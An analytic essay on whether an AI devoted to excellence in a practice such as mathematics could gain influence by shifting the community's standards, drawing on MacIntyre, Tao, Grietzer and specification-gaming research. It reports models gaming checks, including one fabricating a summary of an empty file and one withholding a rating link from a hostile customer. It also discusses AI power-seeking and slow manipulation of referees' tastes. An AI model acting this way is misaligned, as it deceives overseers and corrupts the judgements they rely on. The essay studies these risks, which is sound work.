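# How an AI could gain influence by changing a practice's standards of excellence

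## What a practice is and who sets its standards

Moral philosophers call an activity a practice when the people who take part in it keep standards of good work, teach them to newcomers and sometimes revise them. Mathematics, chess, medicine and fiction are examples. *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, brought the idea into AI safety by proposing AI systems that pursue excellence in a practice instead of pursuing a goal. Such a system would influence the future by doing excellent work. But the practice's community decides what counts as excellent, and a very productive AI could also change those standards. Whether it could, and how, depends first on what a standard consists of and who has a say in it.

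### Practices and their goods

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the word "practice" its technical sense in *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from his book *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity that offers goods of its own, which people obtain by trying to meet its standards of excellence. Those standards partly define the activity, so someone who moves chess pieces with no regard for what makes a move good is barely playing chess. In pursuing the standards, people also extend their ability to excel and their understanding of what the activity is for.

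MacIntyre counts chess, football, architecture, farming, physics, history, painting and music as practices. He excludes tic-tac-toe, bricklaying and planting turnips because a practice is more than a set of technical skills. The boundary is open to argument. Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025), in *Practice, Reason, and the Good*, cite scholars who have claimed that accounting, banking and the manufacture of medicines are practices. Go probably qualifies because it is so similar to chess, and programming seems to fit the definition at least where programmers maintain shared code and argue about what makes it good.

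MacIntyre illustrates internal and external goods with the example of an adult teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who wants candy but has no interest in the game. The adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and the same again for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time, one hopes, the child comes to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating becomes pointless.

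Candy is an external good, as are money, status and power in adult life, because chess can bring them but so can many other activities. An internal good is one that a person can have only by taking part in chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre adds that people recognise internal goods through the experience of taking part, and concludes that those without that experience are not competent to judge them. External goods become somebody's property, and typically the more one person has, the less remains for others. An internal good enriches the whole community, as happened when Turner transformed the seascape and W. G. Grace transformed batting.

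MacIntyre holds that no practice survives for long without institutions, such as chess clubs, physics laboratories and hospitals. The people who run these institutions must raise money and hand out posts and prestige. He also thinks institutions are a constant danger to practices, because the pursuit of money and rank can crowd out care for the work, and he relies on participants' honesty, courage and justice to resist it. Bernacchio and Sinnicks give the example of banking, which, according to one scholar, used to be a practice but lost its character under institutional targets and market competition.

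### Newcomers, experts and outsiders

Someone who takes up a practice must first accept its standards. MacIntyre writes that a listener who will not admit to being a poor judge of music will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* gives the example of a chess player who simply declares himself a grandmaster, and says other players would stop treating him as part of the game.

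This deference has limits, because the standards a newcomer accepts are only the best so far, and MacIntyre says they are open to criticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that players begin to have some input into the standards as they gain experience, and that the community as a whole can agree to change even the rules if the change fits the principles of the game as it has developed.

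Much of the change in standards happens less formally, through the work itself. MacIntyre's example is the painted face. In medieval pictures of saints, the face was an icon, and the question of whether it resembled the saint did not arise. In the fifteenth century, some Flemish and German painters made likeness the aim. Rembrandt later combined the two in a kind of portrait that had been inconceivable before. People learned from these pictures to want something different from a portrait, and this changed the standard by which portraits were judged.

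This may seem to leave insiders judging insiders. If only experienced participants can recognise the internal goods, it is hard to see what standing an outsider has to say that a practice has gone wrong. Bernacchio and Sinnicks concede that nobody can justify a practice from its own perspective to a critic who thinks other goals matter more. They turn to MacIntyre's later books, where he grounds practices in human nature. On his account, taking part in practices teaches people to step back from their desires and weigh reasons. The norms that make shared deliberation possible then give practitioners reason to listen to outside critics, even those who want the practice abandoned, but give those critics little say in what the practitioners decide.

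### The example of mathematics

A single standard can include many qualities. Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* lists twenty-one that can make mathematics good, and ends the list with "etc., etc." They include solving a major problem, a new technique, a unifying theory, clear exposition, good taste in choosing what to work on, rigour, beauty, usefulness and depth. Mathematicians have no agreed ranking of these qualities. Fields need different things at different stages, schools attract people who like the same approach, and individuals are good at different kinds of work.

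Tao thinks this variety is healthy and worries about fields that lose it. He imagines one field that keeps generalising and refining its results for their own sake and drifts without direction, and another that reveres its classical theorems and produces ever shorter proofs of them but nothing new. Both would look busy but risk losing their relevance and their supply of young mathematicians. Because money, attention, talent and pages in top journals are scarce, he thinks a field should have a partial consensus on what to prize, which people inside and outside the field keep debating. He warns that a consensus can unbalance a field if nobody notices and corrects the imbalance in time. He says the correction comes from contact with other fields and with other cultures of good mathematics, so it presumably works only as long as those other cultures exist.

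Despite this variety, Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others. His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set of whole numbers with positive density (roughly, one that takes up more than a vanishing share of them all) contains evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of any length. Endre Szemerédi's proof was intricate and hard to follow, but a tool from it, the regularity lemma, turned out to have many uses in the study of networks and elsewhere. Hillel Furstenberg then proved the theorem again using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, and Timothy Gowers did so using Fourier analysis. Tao and Ben Green combined ideas from several of these lines to prove that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced runs of any length. From this, Tao tentatively conjectures that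 the separate qualities may all be routes to one universal notion of good mathematics.

Tao's evidence is a single success, described in hindsight by one of the people who achieved it, and he grants that it is hard to predict without hindsight which work will prove fruitful. Fruitfulness also depends on what later mathematicians choose to build on, and they choose partly by the standard they have learned. If everyone in a field had learned to prize one style, that style would look fruitful.

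### Criteria, canon and judges

A standard of excellence has three parts. The stated criteria are what practitioners can write down, such as the rules of a game, a journal's instructions to its referees, or Tao's twenty-one qualities. The canon is the admired examples that newcomers learn from and people compare new work against, such as the recorded games that aspiring grandmasters study. The judges are those whose verdicts count, including referees, editors, prize juries, teachers, senior practitioners and, increasingly, AI systems. MacIntyre does not make this division, but his account includes all three parts.

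The parts depend on one another. "Deep" is on Tao's list, but students learn what the word means from theorems that mathematicians call deep. Judges get their taste from the canon, and they help decide which new works join it. So a change in one part will tend to spread to the others, and it may show up last in the written criteria. For example, mathematicians could go on praising depth long after they had started applying the word to different theorems.

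### Anchored and open criteria

A criterion is anchored if something other than the community's opinion, such as a calculation or the result of a game, settles whether it has been met. It is open if only the community's judgement can settle that.

Correctness in mathematics is anchored, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof in a formal language, accepts or rejects the proof regardless of what anyone thinks of the theorem. Depth and beauty are open, and Tao notes that most of the qualities on his list, except rigour, are somewhat subjective. In Go, the final score settles who won, but whether a move was beautiful or a style is worth imitating is open. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) recall in *Specification gaming* that move 37 by the program AlphaGo, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised human experts. AlphaGo won the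 game, and the result did not depend on anyone's approval.

Fiction has few anchored criteria, and those it has are modest. According to Fancyclopedia's *Best Novella Hugo*, the novella category of the Hugo Awards for science fiction and fantasy takes works of 17,500 to 40,000 words, which anyone can check by counting. No anchored criterion determines which novella is the best of its year, and voters choose the winner in a two-stage ballot.

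In programming, researchers have measured how much results can differ between the two kinds of criterion. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix faults in real software, and a fix passes if it meets automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a shared body of code, to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and across five models the pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher under the tests than under the maintainers' review.

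Newer models have since overtaken these five, but two details of the study still bear on the distinction. Many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not style, so an anchored check can be firm and still miss much of what it is meant to catch. The maintainers' judgments were not a fixed standard either. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent.

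An anchor also doesn't determine how much it should count. Tao and Green took a construction they needed from a paper whose authors had retracted it over an unrelated error, later repaired, and Tao concluded that mathematics need not be correct in every detail to be valuable. A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not how much correctness matters relative to insight or taste. In 2026, open dispute arose over what to value in mathematics once AI systems supply many of the proofs.

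### Training on a score

Developers train AI systems partly by reward. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the main sources of the score. One is human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or run tests on it. For work with no single right answer, such as medical advice, a second AI model can judge the response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely illness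 and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and takes off 4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that names the illness, leaves out the explanation and recommends the dangerous dose scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125.

A known solution is thus an anchored criterion, while human raters and AI judges have roughly the same role as referees and prize juries in a practice. Their mistakes enter the reward, but the effects are less consistent than one might expect. Plesner and colleagues trained small models under a range of AI judges. The judges that agreed best with a strong reference model did not always produce the best-trained models, but very weak judges could do real harm.

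The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can sometimes raise it without doing what they want. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective but misses the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets up a simple case. A model has a set of tasks to complete, including summarising an article, but the article's file is empty. The prompt mentions that a loose automatic check will look for an answer to every task in the right basic format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the file was empty, read the checking program and made up a summary in the format that earned a high score. The model was in much the same position as the child who plays chess for candy.

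Gaming specifications was common among the models in the study, which date mostly from 2025. All the frontier models gamed their specifications at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reward-based training in reasoning gamed them 32 to 170 per cent more often than its predecessor.

In the case of the missing article, the model gets past the check without changing it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that outside a simulation, an agent's actions may also affect the measure of its success, though designers commonly assume they can't. This may happen in particular when the measure is people's preferences, as it is with any open criterion. Their hypothetical example is a system that gives drivers directions. It could satisfy its users by directing them well or by nudging them to choose destinations that are easier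 to reach.

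## The proposal to confine an AI to a practice's own channels

Peli Grietzer set out the proposal in *After Orthogonality*, which The Gradient published in February 2026. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, a common assumption in AI safety that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Grietzer denies that rational agents need final goals. He thinks people act rationally when they fit their actions to a practice, and that an AI would be safer if it reasoned the same way.

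### "Promote x x-ingly"

Grietzer sums up this kind of reasoning in the formula "promote x x-ingly". Artists promote art by making art, and people who care about honesty promote it honestly. He contrasts this with consequentialism, by which he roughly means assessing means and outcomes separately and usually letting the outcome decide. A consequentialist who valued mathematics would choose whichever action led to the most good mathematics in the future, whether that was publishing a proof or bribing a minister. A mathematician who follows Grietzer's formula also wants good mathematics in the future, but tries to bring it about by doing good mathematics now, so her proof is both an example of what she values and a cause of more of it.

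The two kinds of agent draw opposite conclusions when they find that an apparent value reliably produces other good things. A consequentialist tends to suspect that the value was only ever a means to those things. Grietzer takes the finding as evidence that the value is real. People who defend research in quantum physics often mention the technology that came out of it, without meaning that the physics is worth only as much as the technology. Grietzer reads them as showing that the field is a fruitful part of a larger whole.

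Grietzer also thinks that a total such as "all the excellence in philosophy" has a clear meaning only for someone working inside the practice. He thinks there are only arbitrary answers to questions such as whether we should fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece if Aristotle's achievements are among the greatest in philosophy. A philosopher never has to answer such questions, because at most she compares the paths that her own work might open for the philosophy she belongs to.

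### Excellence that promotes itself

The formula works only if acting well in a practice tends to produce more good action later. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and derives it from Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. In mathematics, the condition is that the most excellent mathematical actions are, in ordinary circumstances, roughly the mathematical actions that best promote excellent mathematics in future. If no property of mathematical work met this condition, he says, "mathematical excellence" would refer to nothing.

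The condition covers only mathematical actions, so winning a lottery and endowing an institute doesn't count against it, even though that might do more for mathematics than any theorem. The phrase "ordinary circumstances" excludes cases like one Grietzer describes in a note, where a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars to mathematical research if the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics available, though far from the best.

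The evidence for the condition comes mostly from a single case study by Tao. Grietzer also briefly grants that more than one property might meet the condition, though he notes that he never meant his conditions as a full definition of excellence. This matters because the condition might not settle which standard a field should adopt. Suppose that a taste for short, surprising proofs and a taste for long, systematic theories would each sustain itself once a field had adopted it. Both would then meet the material efficacy condition, and the field would need some other basis for choosing between them.

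### Attempted excellence as a filter

Grietzer argues that people who value a practice mostly try to shape its future by attempting excellent work in it, and that this commitment filters what they do. A scientist who wants a theory to spread submits research and relies on its quality to persuade others. The practice then works somewhat like natural selection. Its members make many attempts, those that help the practice flourish catch on, and their qualities spread. This process, rather than any one member's plan, sets the direction of the field. Grietzer admits that the filter is imperfect, since some kinds of bad work also spread themselves.

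He contrasts this with a science whose members also use propaganda, fraud, threats, bribery and slander to spread what they believe is true. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* (2016) as evidence that people who love truth might behave this way. Bright was responding to reformers who blame scientific fraud on the desire for credit and want scientists to care more about truth.

In Bright's model, a field investigates one question with a fixed set of possible answers. Each scholar's private research points to one of them, not necessarily the true one. Each scholar then publishes an answer, and the field chooses which answer to accept through something like an election. Credit seekers want the field to accept the answer they published. Truth seekers want it to accept the true answer, whoever published it. Scholars of a mixed type want the answer they published to be both accepted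 and true. A scholar commits fraud by publishing an answer other than the one their own research pointed to.

Suppose there are three scholars and two possible answers, J and K, and the majority wins. One colleague has published J and the other K, so the third scholar decides the outcome. Her experiment pointed to J, but she is convinced that it misled her and that K is true. If she is a credit seeker, she will be on the winning side whichever answer she publishes, so even a small risk of punishment for fraud will make her report J honestly. If she is a truth seeker, she will tell what Bright calls a noble lie and publish K, a result she never obtained, because she believes this will bring the field to the truth.

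Bright proves that turning credit seekers into the mixed type reduces the temptation to commit fraud only when scholars don't think they can sway the field. When they think they can, the change can create a new temptation. Pure truth seekers have reason to lie in fewer situations than the mixed type, and scholars who are nearly certain of their own results have no reason to lie for the truth's sake. But Bright warns that a concern for truth is most likely to tempt the scholars who are most able to move opinion.

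Grietzer claims more than Bright proved when he writes that a community of consequentialist scientists devoted to truth will predictably use the whole range of dirty methods. Bright's model includes only one kind of misconduct, and it shows that truth seekers can have reason to commit it, not that they usually will.

The example of the casting vote also raises a difficulty for the filter, because the scholar tells her noble lie by publishing a paper, which is the channel science provides for changing people's minds. Her paper fails Grietzer's test only because it isn't an honest attempt at good science. So confining an AI to publishing, reviewing and teaching would not be enough. Its contributions would also have to be sincere, which is much harder for others to check, and a very productive AI might hold the casting vote often.

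### The decision rule

Grietzer proposes a rule by which an agent could promote x x-ingly. Every action gets a rating for its x-ness, meaning how kind it is, say, if x is kindness. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest value on this scale:

value of a = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected total x-ness of the agent's future actions, given a)

Both f and g are bounded, and g has the tighter bound. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 2. An AI devoted to kindness would accept a slightly less kind act today if it made the AI much kinder in future. But no amount of future kindness could make up for a cruel act now that lowered f by more than 2 points. Grietzer adds in a note that a richer version might include a third term for everyone else's future actions.

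He offers the rule for qualities such as kindness and honesty, which people can bring to any activity. He thinks mathematics has less need of it, because the structure of the field mostly serves the same purpose as long as agents keep to mathematical actions. Applying the rule to a mathematician AI therefore extends the essay. The extension is natural because Grietzer's earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023), states the same rule and cites Tao's description of good mathematics as a prototype of a property that promotes itself.

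One reader of that post called the idea meaningless or tautological and asked for a definition based on axioms or measurements. Grietzer pointed to the rule and added that it should produce a robust motive only where x reliably promotes itself. He illustrates part of this requirement with someone who dreams of great acting. She could become President of the United States and use her fame to attract the best directors, or she could start in a regional theatre and attract better directors by acting well. Acting meets the requirement if the theatre route usually works about as well as the presidency, because she then doesn't need to seek general power first.

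This answers the charge of tautology, but it doesn't settle where the ratings come from. For an open criterion such as mathematical depth, they have to come from the community's judgement. The rule also doesn't specify whether the agent should rate its future work by today's standard or by the community's standard at that time.

### The case for a mathematician AI

Grietzer asks what would happen if developers trained an AI to promote mathematics mathematically. He answers that it would care about influencing the future only by feeding excellent work into the process through which mathematics spreads excellence. He doesn't number his steps, but the case for thinking this safe needs something like the following:

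1. Training can give an AI a working grasp of mathematical excellence and a commitment to promote it only through mathematical actions.
2. Among mathematical actions, the most excellent are, in ordinary circumstances, roughly those that best promote excellent mathematics in future.
3. So the AI will try to shape the future only by contributing excellent mathematics.
4. The practice selects among attempts at excellence and spreads those that help it flourish.
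5. The practice's norms may change along the way, but the succession of norms that it reaches through sincere attempts at excellence partly defines its ultimate norms.
6. So the AI's influence leaves mathematics in charge of its own direction.

Grietzer calls the prospects good but not simple. His main worry is what counts as a mathematical action. A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI working on a proof opens a programming console, searches the web for new papers and perhaps harvests the Earth for computing power. It isn't obvious which of these actions are part of doing mathematics, and an AI that included harvesting the Earth could satisfy the formula while destroying everything else.

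Grietzer answers that gathering resources belongs to a separate support practice with its own ethic. A couples' therapist serves a relationship without being part of it, and can do that job well or badly. People who raise money for mathematics or build its offices have a similar role. But Grietzer recognizes that the same problem arises in support practices, because a devoted marriage therapist on Mars might also harvest the Earth for computing power to serve one couple better. He concludes that practices are kept from harming one another when their members pursue them carefully, kindly, honestly and peacefully. These general virtues are also practices in his sense, and the decision rule describes how an agent could hold them.

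The answer is reasonable, but it changes the proposal because it now relies on kindness to stop the AI from seizing the world's computers. Devotion to mathematics alone would not stop it. The AI would need several other virtues before it could safely be left to do mathematics.

### Would a virtuous agent still seek power?

Many AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. A LessWrong question, *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, asks whether the argument still applies to an AI that tries to embody certain traits instead of bringing about certain outcomes. Such an AI might still have to reason about outcomes. For example, if it wanted to be a good friend, it might have to plan a birthday party.

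One commenter replied that power helps with virtue too, so an AI devoted to equality might gain control of everyone in order to enforce it. Another answered that the AI would simply take the virtuous action rather than optimise for virtue, and the first asked what the difference was. Under Grietzer's rule, the difference is that the tight bound on g limits how much virtue the agent will give up today for the sake of the future. An agent that maximised its lifetime total of virtuous acts might instead seize power now and be virtuous for centuries afterwards. A third commenter illustrated the general point with a superintelligent child who wants as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and cares about nothing later, and so has no reason to spend those minutes conquering the world. The rule still allows any route to power that requires giving up little virtue at the time.

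A more technical complaint in the same discussion was that nobody has a general method for turning intelligence into virtuous action, whereas maximising a utility function is a general method for pursuing goals. A defender of virtue ethics replied that practical wisdom, in Aristotle's account, already includes predicting consequences. The critic still asked for an explicit algorithm. Grietzer's rule comes close to one, because the agent maximises a sum of two bounded terms, but something else must first supply the x-ness ratings.

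Commenters also worried about the AI's planning. Keeping the planner that organises the birthday party in the service of friendship may be as hard as controlling any other powerful planner. If the tasks are difficult and open-ended, power will be useful for them whatever the motive. The best reply, from Grietzer's essay, is that an agent can apply the same quality at every level of its planning, so that each sub-task must be done kindly or honestly. This works better for kindness than for mathematics, because some sub-tasks of mathematical work, such as buying a computer, can't be done mathematically.

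In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), Richard Ngo reaches a similar position by considering the alternatives to virtues. An AI with goals has an incentive to gain power over people who don't share them. Fixed rules tend to be too strict in some situations and too loose in others, and an obedient AI can do terrible harm for a bad user. Ngo would prefer to be governed by politicians with integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty, and suggests that the same may hold for AI. He expects virtues to be fairly stable, since a person committed to honesty is harder to talk into a white lie than one who weighs consequences. The main drawback he sees is that virtues leave an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether its training has worked.

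A self-described consequentialist objected that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to rivals willing to do whatever it takes. Ngo's post has a partial answer, which is that honest agents can trust one another and so work together where others would fight among themselves. Neither side offered evidence on whether that advantage is large enough to overcome such rivals.

### Who makes the attempts

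Even if all of this worked, and the AI never stole a computer or told a noble lie, it could still change mathematics through step 5. In a note, Grietzer separates two claims that the step combines. The first is that attempted excellence is the best way to shape the work done in a practice, which he thinks is true mainly as a matter of cause and effect. The second is that it is also the best way to shape the practice's value judgements, which he thinks is principally "true by definition".

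If so, it is hard to say that a practice has gone wrong by this route. If sincere attempts at good mathematics persuaded a community to prize different theorems, the community would not have strayed from its ultimate norms, because the change would help to define them. The word "partly" leaves room for something else to count against the change, but Grietzer says little about what that might be.

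The step is most plausible for the kind of history he has in mind, in which many people with different training and tastes each make a small share of the attempts, so there is variety to select from. If one AI system wrote nine tenths of the papers in a field, referees could reject any of them, but they would be choosing mainly among that system's ideas. Newcomers would learn what "deep" means largely from its theorems. A thousand copies of the system wouldn't restore the variety if they all shared its tastes. Every paper could still be sincere and go through the usual channels, so the resulting norms would satisfy the wording of step 5. But the reason for trusting those norms was that the practice as a whole sets the direction, rather than any single member, and that would no longer be true.

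Grietzer allows that an optimiser able to simulate whole civilisations might not need to rely on the practice's own process. But a much weaker system might still cause trouble. If it could predict which style referees would come to prefer after a year of reading its papers, it could anticipate where the field was heading and steer it legitimately through those papers.

An appendix to the essay describes a process that would give the AI a more direct role in setting the standard. Grietzer suggests that a model successfully trained to promote x x-ingly could become the basis of a new reward model, the system that scores actions during training, if human experts judge that it captures x better than the old one did. Developers could then repeat the process. The experts are a real check in the first round, but by the fifth they may have learned part of their own idea of x from the models they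 are judging.

A commenter on Ngo's post asked more generally how people will create or choose virtues in future, since existing virtues came from a long process of cultural evolution. Ngo suggested a mixture of deferring to that process, letting different people instil different virtues in different AIs, and reasoning about which virtues have good properties and consequences. When the commenter pointed out that the process had involved a lot of conquest, Ngo replied that deferring to it might just mean trying less hard to build one global culture, so more variation could arise. This fits step 5 well, because it protects the variety that selection needs. It also shows that something has to produce that variety, and that a single dominant AI wouldn't.

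Another commenter thought that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree greatly about how to apply them. A defender of virtue ethics could reply that applying them well is a skill, and that an honest person thinks hard about what honesty requires in each case. But the meaning of "honour" can drift, as the meaning of "depth" can, and an agent that judges well at each moment might follow the change without noticing.

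Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes how an AI might cause such a change in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He imagines an AI with both a desire for a certain outcome, such as a world filled with pleasure, and a virtue-like wish to respect people's preferences and follow social norms. Byrnes worries that the desire for the outcome would eventually win, because the AI could gradually and even unintentionally shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. He isn't sure this would happen. He also doesn't think it would help to have the AI rely on human judgements of good and bad, since those can shift in the same way.

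Grietzer could reply that Byrnes's AI goes wrong because it aims at a separate outcome, which his own mathematician does not. This is the best reply available, and it would be enough if an AI committed to mathematics had nothing to gain from a change in the norms. But the forward-looking term in Grietzer's rule rewards the AI for future work that is rated highly, and the AI could get higher ratings if the community became more generous in rating the kind of work it already does.

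## Influence through a standard and influence over a standard

An AI mathematician whose papers win praise influences mathematics through the community's standard. If its papers also change what the community later praises, it has influence over the standard. One paper can do both, so the difference needs a definition that someone could in principle check.

Suppose two panels of equally experienced mathematicians rank the same set of papers. One panel comes from a community that has read the AI's work for ten years, and the other from a community that is the same except that it never had the AI. The AI has influence over the standard to the extent that the panels rank the papers differently when they have the same information about them. They need the same information because new facts also change rankings. For example, mathematicians value a lemma more when somebody finds a use for it, even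 though their idea of good mathematics hasn't changed.

Nobody can observe the second community, and it isn't obvious what it should contain. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. People's preferences shift anyway, so researchers have to estimate the shifts that would have happened without the program. But "without the program" could mean random recommendations, a competitor's program or no platform at all. In mathematics, the comparison could be a field with far fewer papers, or one where humans had written the missing ones.

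### Four ways to affect mathematics

A practice's nominal channels are the routes by which it officially takes up contributions. In mathematics they are submission, review, publication, exposition and teaching. An AI mathematician could affect the field in four ways, some of which use only these channels:

1. It succeeds under the present standard. It proves a conjecture that mathematicians wanted proved, and referees accept the proof for reasons they already held.
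2. Its work changes what judges admire. Referees who read its proofs come to want other proofs to be like them.
3. It changes judges by acts other than work, such as payment, threats or flattery.
4. It changes who judges.

Work that changes what judges admire goes entirely through a practice's official channels. The AI submits a paper, a referee recommends it, a journal publishes it, and students learn from it what a good paper looks like. In an essay in The Gradient, Grietzer asks whether an AI mathematician would seek resources only "by impressing us with excellent mathematical work". But impressing people can also change their standards. Painters did this when they taught people to want likeness in a portrait, and standards often improve this way. A rule that prevented such changes would also stop mathematicians from learning from one another.

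According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), individuals acting alone cannot change the norms that govern how strangers treat one another, though deliberate collective action can. If a large field's standards work similarly, a single human author will seldom change them. An AI that writes most of a field's papers would be new in that it is a single producer with the output of a collective, so it might escape that limit.

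Payment, threats and flattery fall outside the channels, but they don't always affect the standard. A referee who takes money to accept a weak paper may still think it weak. Years of flattery are more likely to change what the referee sincerely admires.

The people who judge work can change without anyone changing their mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between changing what a given user likes and changing which users a recommender has. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. In mathematics, referees who dislike the AI's style might move to other fields while students who like it take their places. This stays inside the practice's channels if the AI has only published and taught. Refereeing by the AI also stays inside them if an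 editor invites it. Lobbying a department to hire an admirer falls outside them. Suggesting referees for one's own paper is borderline, since many journals allow it but don't expect authors to pick the lenient ones.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a crude version of choosing one's judges. A model working in customer service has to send each customer a link for rating its performance. One customer is friendly and the other is belligerent. The model games the test if it leaves out the link more often for the belligerent one.

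### Why the influence is hidden

Suppose referees mark each paper out of 10 for completeness and for insight, put 30 per cent of the weight on completeness, and accept any paper with a weighted average of at least 7. The AI's typical paper gets 10 for completeness and 6 for insight, so it scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. A typical human paper gets 5 for completeness and 9 for insight, so it scores 7.8. Referees accept both. Now suppose that each year of reading the AI's papers leads referees to raise the weight on completeness by 5 percentage points. After five years the weight is 55 per cent. The AI's paper then scores 8.2 and the human paper scores 6.8, so referees accept the AI's paper and reject the human one.

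Every paper by the AI met the standard in force at the time, and the referees applied that standard correctly, so checking the papers one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The influence shows only when decisions from different times are compared. For example, an editor might send out a paper that the journal accepted five years earlier and find that the referees now reject it.

Writers on manipulation usually use "hidden" differently. Carroll and colleagues use "covertness" to mean the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change them, and they count influence that a person knows about and agrees to as persuasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, since a guilt trip can work in the open. An AI mathematician could likewise announce its tastes in advance, and referees could still miss the drift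 because each year's change is small.

Krueger and colleagues use "hidden" in yet another sense. They call an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if the incentive weren't there, so the incentive is hidden from the AI rather than from the judges.

### Intended, learned and unaimed influence

The same papers and drift in standards could come from an AI that wants the drift, one whose training happened to favour it, or one that just writes a lot.

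Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for the intended kind. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action when another action would be just as good for it if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

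An AI might similarly choose a long, exhaustive proof over a short one. To find out why, we can imagine that the short proof was guaranteed to shift referees' tastes just as much. If the AI would then find the two proofs equally attractive, it chose the long one in order to shift tastes. If it would still prefer the long proof because it settles more cases, shifting tastes was not its only reason. When an AI has mixed motives, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice.

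An AI can also learn to shift a standard without representing this as a goal. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of learning with a program too simple to hold a plan. It had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, and training adjusted only these two predictions. At any single step, the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Under ordinary training, the program didn't learn to exploit this. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The high prediction could then become common, because copies that made it did better later and survived. Similarly, if developers kept whichever version of an AI mathematician earned the best reviews over several years, they could select one that shifts referees'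 tastes, even though no version planned to.

It is hard to tell learned influence from intended influence in more capable models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming rose after reward-based training, by an average of 43 per cent in settings without programming and 301 per cent in programming. The trained models also mentioned more often that they could score well without doing the task, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought about this more or only mentioned it more.

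Unaimed influence needs neither a plan nor selection. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how generative AI can help form norms because so much writing, programming and teaching now passes through it. The paper bases this on a general reading of the literature and does not measure any one standard. It also notes that user feedback and retraining change the AI in turn. So influence that began as a by-product of heavy use could become learned if developers retrain the AI on the verdicts of judges whose tastes it has shifted.

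Experiments could in principle distinguish the three. If an AI that intends to shift tastes learns that its referees' tastes cannot change, it loses a reason to write in the style that shifts them. An AI with a learned habit would probably keep writing that way, but a version trained from the start with unchanging referees could not have learned the habit. If the influence is unaimed, neither the discovery nor the different training affects what the AI writes.

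### The argument that this is specification gaming

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. Their definition doesn't require the AI to have meant anything by it. The case for including influence over a standard can then run as follows:

1. Developers score the AI's work by the community's verdict, because depth and beauty have no other measure.
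2. They use the verdict because they want good mathematics.
3. The AI's papers change the judges, who then give higher marks to the kind of paper it already writes.
4. The judges have learned nothing that would justify the higher marks by the reasons they held before.
5. So part of the AI's later score comes from the change in the judges and not from better mathematics.
6. The developers did not intend the AI to raise its score this way.
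7. So the AI has gamed its specification.

Krueger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a recommender that improves its accuracy by making its users easier to predict. They call this a form of cheating because the program changed the task instead of solving it as intended. In a footnote, they exempt preference changes that result from good arguments or evidence, and premise 4 includes the same exemption for mathematics.

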